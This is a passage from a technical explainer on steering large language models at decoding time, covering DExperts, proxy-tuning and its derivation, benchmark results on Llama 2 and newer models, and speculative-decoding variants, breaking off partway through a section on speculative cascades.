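Liu and colleagues gave GPT-2 Large 10,000 harmless prompts and sampled 25 continuations of each. Without steering, 52.0% of the prompts led to at least one toxic continuation. Steering with the smallest expert and anti-expert cut this to 11.8%, and steering with a pair that were each the size of the base model cut it to 12.8%. Steering also made the text less natural, especially with the small pair. Perplexity, measured by a larger model, rose from 25.5 to 38.2 with the small pair and to 32.4 with the large pair.

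The expert on its own was not much better than the base model, producing toxic continuations for 46.4% of prompts. Most of the improvement therefore came from the difference between the two fine-tuned models. The same pair also lowered the figure from 51.5% to 11.1% for GPT-3 Ada, which Liu and colleagues could access only through OpenAI's API.

### Adding the change that fine-tuning made

Two later teams replaced the opposed pair with a single small model before and after fine-tuning. Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, called the method emulated fine-tuning. Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, whose first author had also led the work on DExperts, called it proxy-tuning. The formula is

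new logit = large untuned + small tuned − small untuned

With q⁺ for the small tuned model's probabilities, softmax turns this into

new probability = p × (q⁺/q), rescaled to sum to one

If fine-tuning made a token three times as likely in the small model, the token's weight in the large model triples too.

The terms can also be grouped differently:

new logit = small tuned + (large untuned − small untuned)

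The same calculation can be described as starting with the small tuned model and adding the large-minus-small contrast that contrastive decoding uses. This description suggests a stricter test, which is whether the result is better than the small tuned model alone. If it isn't, the large model has contributed nothing, and the user could have run just the small one.

In the four-token example, suppose that fine-tuning moves the small model's probabilities from (0.75, 0.14, 0.10, 0.01) to (0.375, 0.28, 0.30, 0.045).

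| Token | Large untuned, p | Small untuned, q | Small tuned, q⁺ | q⁺/q | p × (q⁺/q) | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 2.0 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 3.0 | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| D | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.045 | 4.5 | 0.18 | 0.12 |

The combination clearly favors B, even though all three models rank A first and the small tuned model ranks B third. Fine-tuning lowered the small model's probability for A, and the large model already gave B about twice the probability that the small untuned model did. B comes out ahead only because of both effects. If tuning lowers the small model's probability for an obvious but wrong answer, and the large model ranks the alternatives more accurately, the combination can pick a right answer that none of the three models would have chosen.

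The calculation would give the same answer if both shifts were mistakes, and no single model would then support that answer. Another danger is that small models estimate rare tokens badly, so the ratio between two such estimates can be mostly noise. Fine-tuning raised D's probability in the small model by only 3.5 percentage points, but this multiplied it by 4.5, which is enough to triple D's probability in the large model. The DExperts filter, with a nucleus of 0.9, would remove D and leave B with a probability of 0.45.

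The outcome also depends on the strength β, which multiplies the difference. A still ranks first when β is below about 0.37, and C overtakes B when β is above about 1.55. At β = 2, the value DExperts used against toxicity, C gets 0.40 and D gets 0.23. Proxy-tuning normally uses β = 1, for a theoretical reason.

### Why the ratio should carry the training

Mitchell and colleagues describe fine-tuning as a search for high reward with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Let π₀(y) be the probability that the starting model gives to a complete response y, r(y) the reward for that response, and λ the weight of the penalty. Fine-tuning looks for the distribution π that maximises

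average of r(y) under π − λ × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where the KL divergence is the average of log(π/π₀) under π. Both terms are averages under π, so they combine into one sum:

Σ π(y) [r(y) − λ log(π(y)/π₀(y))]

Now define a new distribution

π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/λ) / Z

where Z is the total that makes the probabilities sum to one. Substituting this into the sum gives

λ log Z − λ × KL(π ‖ π*)

Z doesn't depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the best choice is π = π*. The tuned model's distribution is therefore proportional to the starting model's distribution times the exponentiated reward.

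Rearranging gives

log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) = r(y)/λ − log Z

For a given prompt, log Z is the same for every response, so it cancels when the program rescales the probabilities. The log-ratio of the small tuned model to the small untuned one is therefore an "implicit reward", the reward in another form. Fine-tuning the large model with the same reward and penalty would give a distribution proportional to p × exp(r/λ), and so to p × (q⁺/q). This is the proxy-tuning formula with β = 1.

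This argument applies even if the small model was not trained with a reward. Mitchell and colleagues point out that any tuned model is the solution to such a problem if its log-ratio serves as the reward. The argument depends instead on the assumption that the large model would have learned the same reward as the small one. That is plausible for politeness or a fixed answer format, but less so for mathematics, where a small model may learn to write tidy steps while a large one, given the same examples, learns to solve the problem.

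Some independent evidence suggests that the ratio reflects the training. *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding* shows that if fine-tuning changes the weights only a little, the log-ratio for a token approximately equals the weight change multiplied by the gradient of the token's log-probability. A token scores high if raising its probability would move the weights in the same direction as fine-tuning did. In the experiments, students in all nine teacher-student pairings scored higher on WildBench, a test of instruction-following, when they learned from text chosen by this ratio instead of the teacher's ordinary responses. An automatic judge rated the two kinds of text about equally good, so better writing is unlikely to explain the gain.

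#### Exact for responses, approximate for tokens

The derivation concerns complete responses. Using it exactly would require computing Z by summing over every possible response, which is impossible, so in practice the program rescales the probabilities at each token.

The token-by-token version accounts for a token's own ratio, but the token's exact probability also depends on the ratios of everything that could follow it. The missing factor is the average of q⁺/q over possible continuations, weighted by the large model's probabilities. If the large model and the small untuned model were identical, this average would always be one, because Σ q × (q⁺/q) = Σ q⁺ = 1, and the token-by-token version would be exact. When they differ, the average can be above or below one.

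Suppose that the formula gives two opening words, X and Y, equal weight. After Y, all three models agree, so the average ratio is one. After X, there are two possible endings. The large model gives the first a probability of 0.8, the small untuned model gives it 0.5 and the small tuned model gives it 0.9. The average ratio is then

0.8 × (0.9/0.5) + 0.2 × (0.1/0.5) = 1.48

The exact distribution gives X a probability of about 60% (1.48 out of 2.48), while the token-by-token version gives it 50%. The token-by-token version can't account for X leading to endings that the training makes more likely and that have a high probability under the large model. Over a long response, such differences may cancel or build up. Using the ratio to choose among complete passages comes closer to the exact distribution.

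### What grows with pre-training and what with fine-tuning

Mitchell and colleagues were more interested in what a model learns at each stage of its training than in saving money. The formula lets a researcher combine pre-training at one size with fine-tuning at another. Up-scaling, which is the same as proxy-tuning, adds a small model's fine-tuning to a large untuned model. Down-scaling takes the change from fine-tuning a large model and adds it to a small untuned one. It has no practical use, since anyone able to do it already has the large tuned model.

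The experiments tested both up-scaling and down-scaling on Llama 1, Llama 2 and Falcon models. The small models had 7 billion weights and the large ones had up to 180 billion. GPT-4 judged how factual and helpful the responses were on 256 everyday requests and 256 questions from a forum where people ask for simple explanations. On a scale where the small tuned model scores 0 and the large tuned model scores 1, up-scaling reached nearly 0.7 for factuality, with a smaller gain in helpfulness. Down-scaling mostly improved helpfulness. These results fit the common view that models learn facts in pre-training and learn how to respond in fine-tuning.

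The measure of factuality is questionable, though. When Mitchell and colleagues compared GPT-4's judgements with those of human annotators on 100 responses, the two agreed only 61% of the time on whether a response contained an error. They had chosen a model that, according to GPT-4, made errors in about half its responses, so random labels would have agreed with GPT-4 about 50% of the time. They checked 30 of the disagreements and sided with GPT-4 in 77% of them. This supports their choice of judge, but the sample is small and they labelled it themselves.

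The same study tested filters to address unreliable ratios for rare tokens. The filters left the small tuned model's probabilities unchanged for tokens outside that model's own nucleus. The mildest filter cut the average number of factual errors per response from 0.300 to 0.289, but two stronger filters raised it to about 0.35. Helpfulness hardly changed. Noise in rare tokens may be a smaller problem than the example with D suggests, or this kind of filter may be the wrong remedy.

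### The Llama 2 results

In 2024, Liu and colleagues tested the method on standard benchmarks with Llama 2, which comes in three sizes, each with an untuned and a tuned "chat" version. They used the untuned and tuned models with 7 billion weights to steer the untuned models with 13 and 70 billion. These models are several generations old, but the experiment is still the standard reference for the method. The AlpacaFarm score is the percentage of open-ended requests on which GPT-4 preferred the model's response to an older OpenAI model's. The ToxiGen score is the percentage of responses that are toxic, so lower is better. TruthfulQA consists of misleading questions, in multiple-choice and open form.

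| Test | 7B tuned, alone | 13B untuned | 13B proxy-tuned | 13B directly tuned | 70B untuned | 70B proxy-tuned | 70B directly tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm | 82.5 | 2.1 | 83.4 | 87.3 | 3.7 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
| GSM8K | 23.0 | 6.6 | 26.4 | 32.4 | 9.6 | 32.0 | 51.8 |
| ToxiGen | 0.0 | 70.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 55.9 | 38.6 | 57.4 | 61.6 | 42.3 | 59.2 | 68.3 |
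| TruthfulQA, open | 81.3 | 49.1 | 82.0 | 80.4 | 53.9 | 85.1 | 79.6 |

Liu and colleagues report that proxy-tuning closed 91.1% of the gap between the untuned and the directly tuned model at 13 billion weights, and 88.1% at 70 billion. Recomputing the average from the scores in the table gives 91.8% and 87.3%, close to the reported figures.

But this measure makes the method look stronger than it is. The 7-billion chat model on its own closes 87% of the 13-billion gap and 76% of the 70-billion gap. The gap is wide mainly because untuned models often don't answer a bare question. On GSM8K, the untuned 70-billion model scored 9.6% here, but O'Brien and Lewis list 56.8% for Llama 2 when the prompt contains worked examples. That is higher than both the proxy-tuned and the directly tuned models in the table.

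A fairer measure is how much of the gap between the small tuned model and a directly tuned large model proxy-tuning closes. On GSM8K, it closes 36% of the gap at 13 billion weights and 31% at 70 billion, so it misses most of the mathematical ability that direct tuning brings out. On multiple-choice TruthfulQA, it closes about a quarter at both sizes, and on open-ended requests with the 70-billion model, it closes 70%. The large model does contribute, since the proxy-tuned versions beat the small tuned model on every test except ToxiGen, where the difference was a tenth of a point.

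Proxy-tuning produced more truthful answers than direct tuning on open-ended TruthfulQA questions. At 70 billion weights, automatic classifiers rated 92.3% of the proxy-tuned model's answers as true and 92.8% as informative, compared with 85.8% and 93.8% for the directly tuned model. Liu and colleagues suggest that changing the weights damages some of a model's knowledge, which steering leaves intact. Greater caution may also explain some of the gain. When the researchers increased β, truthfulness kept rising, but informativeness peaked at β = 0.4, perhaps because the model declined to answer more often.

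The method changed the 13-billion-parameter model's top choice of token at 13.5% to 24.6% of positions, depending on the test. In GSM8K solutions, it raised the probability of the chosen token by an average of 0.131 to the left of an equals sign, where the model sets up a calculation, and by 0.056 to the right, where it gives the result. Much of what the small pair passes on therefore seems to be how to lay out an answer.

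### Specialised training and a closed model

Liu and colleagues also tried small models with more specialised training. For programming, they used Code Llama, a Llama 2 model that Meta had trained further on code. For trivia questions and GSM8K, they fine-tuned the models themselves.

| Test | 7B tuned, alone | 13B proxy-tuned | 13B directly tuned | 70B proxy-tuned | 70B directly tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
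| Programming (HumanEval) | 68.9 | 65.7 | 78.6 | 70.7 | 89.2 |
| Programming (DS-1000) | 53.6 | 42.8 | 56.9 | 50.6 | 67.6 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 55.8 | 55.9 | 59.5 | 62.7 | 63.1 |
| Word problems (GSM8K) | 40.6 | 43.9 | 51.0 | 53.9 | 67.9 |

On programming, the proxy-tuned models did worse than the small code model alone in three of four cases. Liu and colleagues explain this with the alternative grouping of the formula, which adds the contrast between two general models to the small code model. That contrast contains little information about code, so it doesn't help a model that already specialises in it. The theory fails here for a related reason. Code Llama learned a great deal of new material in training, and the large model would have learned much more from the same text than the small one did.

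On trivia, where the large model can already answer many of the questions, the proxy-tuned 70-billion-parameter model almost matched direct tuning. The fine-tuned word-problem model had learned to mark its final answer with four hash signs, which an untuned model would rarely write, and over 99.7% of the proxy-tuned solutions did the same. Proxy-tuning can transfer this format because it leaves out the DExperts filter. A strict filter on the large model's candidates protects against noise but can also block new behavior that the training was meant to introduce.

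The researchers tested one closed model, GPT-3.5, on multiple-choice questions about recent news. OpenAI's interface showed only the five most likely tokens, but that was enough to choose among four answer letters. Further training on news articles raised the small Llama model's accuracy from 28.4% to 37.2%. Adding the difference between its token scores before and after that training raised GPT-3.5's accuracy slightly, from 54.2% to 56.5%, even though both versions of the small model were much less accurate than GPT-3.5. The test was favourable to the method because the researchers had used the test questions to find the training articles.

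### Tests on newer models

Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025), in *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training*, tested whether the formula can pass on long reasoning, in which a model tries an approach, notices a mistake and goes back. This is harder than passing on a style because the effect has to last over thousands of tokens. They used a model with 1.5 billion weights, tuned on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, to steer Qwen2.5-32B, which had no such training. The scores are averages over eight attempts per question.

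| Test | Small tuned, alone | Large untuned | Combined | Large, directly tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 16.2 | 14.6 | 22.5 | 45.8 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 18.8 | 8.3 | 19.2 | 35.0 |
| AMC 2023 (mathematics) | 51.2 | 57.2 | 62.2 | 76.9 |
| MATH, hardest level | 47.5 | 44.7 | 55.3 | 72.7 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 28.9 | 36.9 | 41.8 | 55.6 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 36.2 | 48.3 | 54.1 | 75.4 |

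The combination beat both of its parts on all six tests, though only narrowly on AIME 2025. This is better evidence for the method than the Llama 2 results, because here the small tuned model scored slightly lower on average than the large untuned one. Longer answers alone don't explain the gain. When Zhang and colleagues inserted words such as "Wait" to make the large model keep going, its answers grew longer but generally not more accurate.

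The combination still closed only 30% of the gap to the directly tuned model in the table, which was trained on 800,000 examples. It closed 45% of the gap to another version trained on 1,000 examples. Zhang and colleagues also describe cases in which the combined model flagged nonexistent contradictions in its own reasoning or never recovered from a wrong assumption.

The same study steered a 32-billion-weight model that could already reason, using the change that reinforcement learning had made in a 1.5-billion-weight model. Scores rose from 45.8 to 47.5 on AIME 2024 and from 35.0 to 37.9 on AIME 2025, although the small tuned model scored only 30.0 and 23.8. The gains amount to 4 and 7 more correct answers, each out of 240 answers to a competition's 30 problems, so they are limited evidence that a weak model can help a strong one.

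*Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) suggests that the pair and the large model can come from different developers. In its experiments, a pair of OLMo 2 models with 1 billion weights each improved Llama 3.1 8B, and the combination also beat the small tuned model.

#### A pair trained without the large model

Xie, Wan and colleagues (2025) report the least favourable results in *Advanced Black-Box Tuning of Large Language Models with Limited API Calls*. They compared the methods on eleven tests, including ones for sentiment, grammar and everyday knowledge, and fine-tuned the small model separately for each. The table gives average accuracy.

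| Pair | Small tuned, alone | Large untuned | Proxy-tuning | Consistent proxy-tuning | Large, directly tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B and 13B | 85.3 | 55.9 | 84.9 | 86.4 | 88.6 |
| Mistral 7B, v0.1 and v0.2 | 87.5 | 77.2 | 81.9 | 86.8 | 90.4 |
| Qwen3, 8B and 14B | 90.8 | 84.9 | 84.0 | 91.8 | 92.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen, 14B and 32B | 90.8 | 79.3 | 87.5 | 92.8 | 94.1 |

Proxy-tuning did worse than the small tuned model alone in all four pairs, and with Qwen3 it did slightly worse than the untuned large model. Xie and colleagues attribute this to the small model's training, which corrects its own mistakes without reference to the large model's. If the large model already gets something right, adding the small model's full correction can overshoot.

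Consistent proxy-tuning, a method from 2024, addresses this. During training, the program adds the large-minus-small contrast to the small model's logits and adjusts the small model until the sum gives the right answer. The small model then learns to correct only what the combination still gets wrong. The method generates text with the same formula, so the improvement in the table supports the criticism. However, the program must query the large model for every training example. Xie and colleagues propose querying it for only about 1.5% of the examples and estimating the rest statistically, which gave similar accuracy.

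They were promoting a rival method, and their tests left the large model little room to improve on the small one. Even when tuned directly, it scored only 1.8 to 3.3 points higher. The Mistral models are also the same size, so that pair doesn't really test a small model against a large one. But Zhang and colleagues found something similar on harder problems. They trained their small model on 10,000 pairs of mathematics answers, one from each model, where only one was right. This raised the average over the six tests by about one point. Results improved in most of the mathematics but worsened in programming, which the extra training had not covered.

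### The price of running three models

Proxy-tuning avoids training the large model but takes more computation for every token, because three models have to run. In tests by Liu and colleagues, it took about 1.5 times as long as a directly tuned model at 70 billion weights and about 2.4 times as long at 13 billion, where the two small models together were larger than the model they steered. Zhang and colleagues, whose small models were much smaller, measured a drop from 10.1 to 7.6 tokens a second. Both programs ran the models one after another. A pilot by Liu and colleagues indicated that running them at the same time on separate chips removes most of the delay, but this takes more hardware.

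Speculative decoding can recover some of the lost time. Mitchell and colleagues had the small tuned model draft several tokens, which the large model and the small untuned model then checked. Many drafts passed because the small tuned model agrees with the combination at most positions. With eight drafted tokens, Llama 2's speed on the forum questions rose from 6.1 to 15.1 tokens a second. The directly tuned 70-billion-parameter model ran at 9.3 without a drafter, which would have made it faster too.

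Fine-tuning requires extra computation only once, whereas proxy-tuning requires it for every response. Proxy-tuning therefore makes most sense for a large model that gets little use, or for one that the user can't fine-tune. In the second case, the model's interface must let the program add each chosen token to the response before choosing the next one. OpenAI's interface for GPT-3.5 could not continue a partly written response, so Liu and colleagues could use proxy-tuning there only for one-token answers.

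## What happens when the small model's drafts are allowed to change the output?

Speculative decoding leaves the output unchanged because it checks each draft against the large model's own distribution. If the same check uses a different distribution, the text follows that one instead. Mitchell and colleagues did this to speed up emulated fine-tuning. Other methods use the idea to get both speed and a change in quality from one small model, or they loosen the check so that more drafts pass.

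### Checking against another distribution

The exact acceptance rule also works with any next-token distribution t in place of p, as long as the program can compute t from the models' predictions. The rule then keeps a drafted token x with probability min(1, t(x)/q(x)) and draws replacements from the positive part of t − q, rescaled to sum to one. The proof still holds because the only property of p it uses is that its probabilities sum to one. *Faster Cascades via Speculative Decoding* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2024) sets out this general form.

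The acceptance rate is now the overlap between t and q, so it rises only if the new target is closer to the small model's distribution than p is. In the four-token example, the small model drafts A, B, C and D with probabilities 0.75, 0.14, 0.10 and 0.01. The table shows how often a draft is accepted under four targets. The contrastive targets use a plausibility threshold of α = 0.1.

| Target | A | B | C | D | Acceptance rate |
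|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal mixture of p and q | 0.625 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.025 | 0.875 |
| Large model, p | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.75 |
| Contrastive, β = 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0 | 0.63 |
| Contrastive, β = 1 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.51 |

Averaging the two models' predictions moves the target distribution towards the small model's, so more drafts pass. Subtracting the small model's predictions moves the target away, and a stronger contrast moves it further. A program that uses the small model as both drafter and negative reference therefore discards more of its drafts.

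### Drafting and subtracting with one model

*Speculative Contrastive Decoding* (Yuan, Lu and colleagues, 2023) uses one small model both to draft tokens and to supply the predictions that contrastive decoding subtracts. The small model drafts four tokens, and the large model processes them in one pass. The program then computes the contrastive distribution at each position and checks the drafts against it. The subtraction takes almost no extra time because the small model already made its predictions while drafting. If every draft passes, though, the small model has to run once more, because the bonus token must also follow the contrastive distribution.

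In the example with β = 0.5, the program keeps a drafted A only 52% of the time, compared with 67% when it checks against p. It always discards D, which is below the plausibility threshold. If a small-model step takes 5% as long as a large-model pass, the expected speedup over the large model alone falls from about 2.5× to 2.0×. With greedy decoding, the small model drafts A but the contrastive score ranks B first, so the program always rejects a draft that ordinary speculative decoding would accept.

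Yuan and colleagues tested the method on Llama 2, using a large model with 70 billion weights and a small one with 7 billion. The large model alone solved 47 of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval, compared with 61 using the 2022 version of the contrast and 55 using the adjustable version. On GSM8K, where they had fine-tuned both models on similar problems, accuracy rose only from 64.2% to 64.4% and 64.9% respectively. O'Brien and Lewis had found a gain of 6.7 points for LLaMA-65B. The plausibility threshold may explain part of the difference. Yuan and colleagues set α to 0.5 on this test, so the top token was the only candidate whenever it had more than two thirds of the probability.

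On Wikipedia text, the 2022 version raised diversity from 0.75 to 0.91 and MAUVE from 0.88 to 0.94. Coherence, which had improved most in the 2022 experiments, did not improve. Scores on AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended requests, did not clearly change. Yuan and colleagues searched for the values of α and β that gave the best scores, so the gains may be somewhat overstated. The accelerated version scored almost exactly the same as plain contrastive decoding, as expected from the proof.

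The speedups were calculated rather than timed. For GSM8K, the calculated speedup is a factor of 3.32 over the large model alone, which implies an acceptance rate of about 0.90. The calculation assumes that a small-model step takes 5% as long as a large-model pass, which looks optimistic for a model with a tenth of the weights. If it took 10% as long, the same acceptance rate would give a speedup of about 2.8. In one published solution, the program mostly rejected tokens that began a sentence or stood for a number, an operation or a name, and kept the routine text in between.

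### Mixtures, and models that take turns

Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Speculative Ensemble*, extended the idea to any combination of two or more models' predictions. A later version of the paper calls the method collaborative decoding via speculation. Its main case is a mixture in which the small model has weight w:

t(x) = w × q(x) + (1 − w) × p(x)

The program accepts a draft with probability min(1, t(x)/q(x)). Since t(x) is never smaller than w × q(x), the program accepts at least a fraction w of the drafts on average, even if the two models' distributions don't overlap. The overlap formula gives the exact rate. Mixing multiplies the rejection rate by 1 − w, so an equal mixture halves it, from 0.25 to 0.125 in the example.

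The large model's pass also yields a bonus token without another run, but that token is drawn from p, not the mixture, so the program can't keep it unchecked. Fu and colleagues treat it as the large model's draft, and the small model checks it on its next run. The two models thus alternate between drafting and checking without wasting a pass.

For the mixtures, Fu and colleagues mostly paired models of equal size, such as Qwen2.5-3B and a version of it trained for programming. Taking turns made generation 1.34 to 1.62 times as fast as the plain mixture, while fixed roles made it 1.06 to 1.27 times as fast. With three models, taking turns made it 1.27 to 1.85 times as fast, and fixed roles made it slightly slower. The gain is only in speed, and the plain mixture is slow to begin with, because two equal models run one after the other take about twice as long per token as one. Even at 1.62 times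 that speed, the mixture is slower than either model alone, so it makes sense only for someone who already wants the combined predictions.

Mixing a large model with a small one lowers output quality. When Fu and colleagues combined Llama 3.1 8B with Llama 3.2 1B, giving the small model more weight steadily increased the speed and gradually lowered the scores. They see an advantage over other relaxed checks because the user at least knows which distribution the text follows.

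The method also works with contrastive decoding. For Llama models, it ran 1.11 to 2.23 times as fast as the plain version, and the speedup shrank as the contrast grew stronger. Fu and colleagues prove that, with some choice of draft lengths, the method is never slower than the plain combination. However, the proof relies on single-token drafts, and longer drafts can still make the method slower.

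### A separate drafter for contrastive decoding

A small model that is good for subtraction may not be a good drafter, because a drafter has to be very fast and propose tokens that will pass the check. In *Decoupled Contrastive Decoding via Expert-Aligned Drafting*, Liu and colleagues used different models for the two jobs. A one-layer EAGLE-3 drafter, trained to imitate the large model, proposes five tokens. The large model and the small model being subtracted then each process all five in one pass, and the program checks the tokens against the contrastive distribution.

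The table gives average speeds under greedy choice over four tests of programming, mathematics, general knowledge and summarisation, relative to plain contrastive decoding.

| Large and small model | β | Speculative contrastive decoding | Collaborative decoding | Decoupled, with EAGLE-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8B and 1B | 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.54 | 1.83 |
| Llama 3, 8B and 1B | 0.5 | 1.34 | 1.40 | 1.65 |
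| Qwen3, 8B and 1.7B | 0.1 | 1.19 | 1.27 | 1.95 |
| Qwen3, 8B and 1.7B | 0.5 | 1.05 | 1.08 | 1.71 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tuned and untuned | 0.1 | 1.12 | 1.15 | 1.77 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tuned and untuned | 0.5 | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.72 |
| Llama 3, 70B class | 0.1 | 1.79 | 1.89 | 2.02 |
| Llama 3, 70B class | 0.5 | 1.69 | 1.75 | 1.96 |

The separate drafter, EAGLE-3, was fastest on average in every row, although the program accepted fewer of its tokens. For the 8B and 1B Llama pair on MMLU, it was faster because each drafting step took 0.6 milliseconds, compared with 3.5 for the small model. With the small model as drafter, a round of five steps and the check took about 24 milliseconds. The program accepted 2.45 drafted tokens per round and produced 3.45 tokens in total, or one every 7.0 milliseconds. With EAGLE-3, a round took about 15.5 milliseconds, including the small model's pass over the draft.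 The program accepted only 1.44 drafted tokens and produced 2.44 in total, or one every 6.4 milliseconds. Plain contrastive decoding took 10.8 milliseconds per token.

In this pair, a small-model step took about half as long as a large-model pass, a ratio ten times what Yuan and colleagues had assumed. The advantage of the separate drafter was smallest in the 70B-class tests, as expected when the small model is much faster than the large one.

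The measurements also confirm the conflict in the four-token example. When β rose from 0 to 0.5 with Qwen3 on MMLU, accepted tokens per round fell by 37% for the small model and by 23% for EAGLE-3. At β = 0.5, both methods that draft with the small model were 3% to 21% slower than plain contrastive decoding on MMLU and on summaries. The drafts were five tokens long, so this doesn't contradict the proof by Fu and colleagues.

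An even simpler drafter, which looks for a matching phrase and proposes the words that followed it, also beat plain contrastive decoding on average. It did best on summaries with the Llama models, where it was about twice as fast, probably because summaries reuse wording from the article.

#### Why the drafter ignores the contrast

There is little to gain from training the drafter on the contrastive distribution, even though the check uses it, because the contrast usually changes the large model's predictions by less than the drafter's own errors do. Liu and colleagues tried this training with two pairs of models on two tests. In three of the four cases, a drafter trained to imitate the large model alone had the most tokens accepted. In the fourth, training on the contrast improved acceptance by less than 1%.

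They also trained one drafter to imitate the large model and another to imitate the small one, then subtracted the second from the first. This made matters worse. If the drafters' errors in log-probability are e₁ and e₂, the combination has the error

(1 + β) × e₁ − β × e₂

The subtraction therefore magnifies the first drafter's mistakes. On GSM8K, at only 32% to 40% of positions, the result came closer to the contrastive distribution than a simple imitation of the large model did.

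#### Compared with the large model alone

Plain contrastive decoding is slower than the large model on its own, so a speedup over it can overstate a method's benefit. Liu and colleagues provide a better comparison by setting β to zero, which makes every version follow the large model's distribution. On GSM8K with the Llama pair, the large model alone ran at 1.27 times the speed of plain contrastive decoding, the decoupled method at 1.75 times, and ordinary speculative decoding with the same drafter at 2.55 times.

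The decoupled method was about 1.4 times as fast as the large model alone. Without the contrast, it would have been twice as fast as the large model. On MMLU, the gain over the large model was only about 10%. The method is designed to match the quality of contrastive decoding, so it is useful if contrast improves the answers. If only speed matters, it is better to leave the small model out.

### A tuned drafter and an untuned large model

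A drafter can also bring the effects of its fine-tuning into the output. In *Reward-Shifted Speculative Sampling Is An Efficient Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Aligner*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained small models on human preferences between responses, then used them to draft for large models that had not had that training. The exact rule would cancel the effect of the training and reject most drafts. With OPT-6.7B, preference training cut the drafter's acceptance rate from 0.33 to 0.08.

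They therefore aim at the proxy-tuning distribution, p × (q⁺/q), where q⁺ is the small model after preference training and q is the same model before it. The tuned model drafts a token x, and the program accepts it with probability

min(1, p(x)/q(x))

The check uses the ratio p/q, which is the target p × (q⁺/q) divided by the drafter's distribution q⁺. After a rejection, the program draws the replacement from the positive part of q⁺ × (p/q − 1), rescaled to sum to one. If every draft passes, it adds no bonus token, because that token would follow the untuned large model. Li and colleagues describe the method as using only two models, but the check also needs q, so the program must also run the version of the small model from before preference training.

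Li and colleagues prove that the output follows the ideal result of preference training with the small model's implicit reward. But the proof assumes that p × (q⁺/q) already sums to one. In general it doesn't, and in the proxy-tuning example from the previous section it sums to 1.51. The table applies the published rule to those numbers.

| Token | Small tuned, q⁺ | Accepted drafts | Replacements | Actual output | Proxy-tuning target |
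|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| B | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| D | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.12 |

For A, B and D, the output probability lies between the small tuned model's probability and the target, while C's is slightly above both. The program accepts too many drafts because it compares them with weights that add up to more than one. Dividing those weights by their total before the check would make the rule exact for each token.

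The experiments used a collection of conversations about helpful and harmless behaviour and limited replies to 128 tokens. A separate reward model, trained on the same collection, scored the replies. The main baseline was best-of-N, in which the large model generates several replies (ten for Llama and five for OPT) and a small reward model picks one.

| Large model and drafter | Small tuned, alone | Large untuned | Best-of-N | Tuned drafter with new rule |
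|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, 0.5B drafter | 3.75 | 5.63 (6.5 s) | 6.37 (58.0 s) | 6.14 (10.7 s) |
| OPT-6.7B, 125M drafter | 3.18 | 3.21 (5.5 s) | 3.28 (22.7 s) | 3.88 (7.8 s) |
| OPT-13B, 350M drafter | 3.45 | 3.13 (9.5 s) | 3.49 (69.4 s) | 4.06 (13.6 s) |

The combination scored higher than either of its parts in all three pairs, but it took about 40% to 65% longer than ordinary generation from the large model. Li and colleagues report that it was 2.9 to 5.4 times as fast as best-of-N, and speed is its main advantage over that method.

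The size of the quality improvement is uncertain because the scores come from a single run. Li and colleagues also tested standard speculative decoding, which should score the same as the large model alone, but it scored 2.00 instead of 3.21 with OPT-6.7B and 3.85 instead of 3.13 with OPT-13B. Noise or a fault in the program must have caused these differences, which are about as large as the gains from the new rule.

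With Llama, the two scores were close, at 5.74 and 5.63, but there the explanation is doubtful. By Li and colleagues' measure, that drafter's implicit reward was higher for the response people had preferred in only 43% of cases, which is worse than guessing. Preference training had also lowered the OPT drafters' own reward scores. The large models' scores rose, but the evidence doesn't establish that the drafters passed on human preferences.

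The paper also reports that the method scored 6.14, beating two versions of Llama-3-8B trained directly on preferences, which scored 5.62 and 4.85. Neither version scored higher than the untuned model's 5.63, so beating them is weak evidence for the method.

### Looser checks that save time

Some methods accept more drafts simply to save time. Narasimhan and colleagues describe a common version that multiplies the chance of acceptance:

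min(1, p(x) / ((1 − s) × q(x)))

At s = 0, this is the exact rule. A larger s accepts more of the tokens to which the small model gives a higher probability than the large model does. In the four-token example, s = 0.2 raises the acceptance rate from 0.75 to 0.875. If replacements still come from the usual residual distribution, A's share of the output rises from 50% to 62.5%. At s = 1/3, every draft is accepted and the output is the small model's text. This kind of check is faster than exact speculative decoding, but it risks lower quality when it accepts drafts that the exact rule would have rightly rejected.

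#### Speculative cascades

Accepting more drafts can also improve the text if the program accepts them where the small model's predictions are better than the large model's. A cascade uses this idea, handling easy cases with a small model and passing hard ones to a large model. A simple cascade for tokens samples from the small model when that model's highest probability is above a threshold, and otherwise runs the large one.

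Such a cascade has two weaknesses. The small model's confidence doesn't reveal whether the large model would do better, and each call to the large model yields only one token. Narasimhan and colleagues solve both with a speculative cascade. The small model drafts several tokens, and the large model processes them in one pass, so the program can compare the two models' confidence at every position. It makes p the target only if

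highest probability in q < highest probability in p − m

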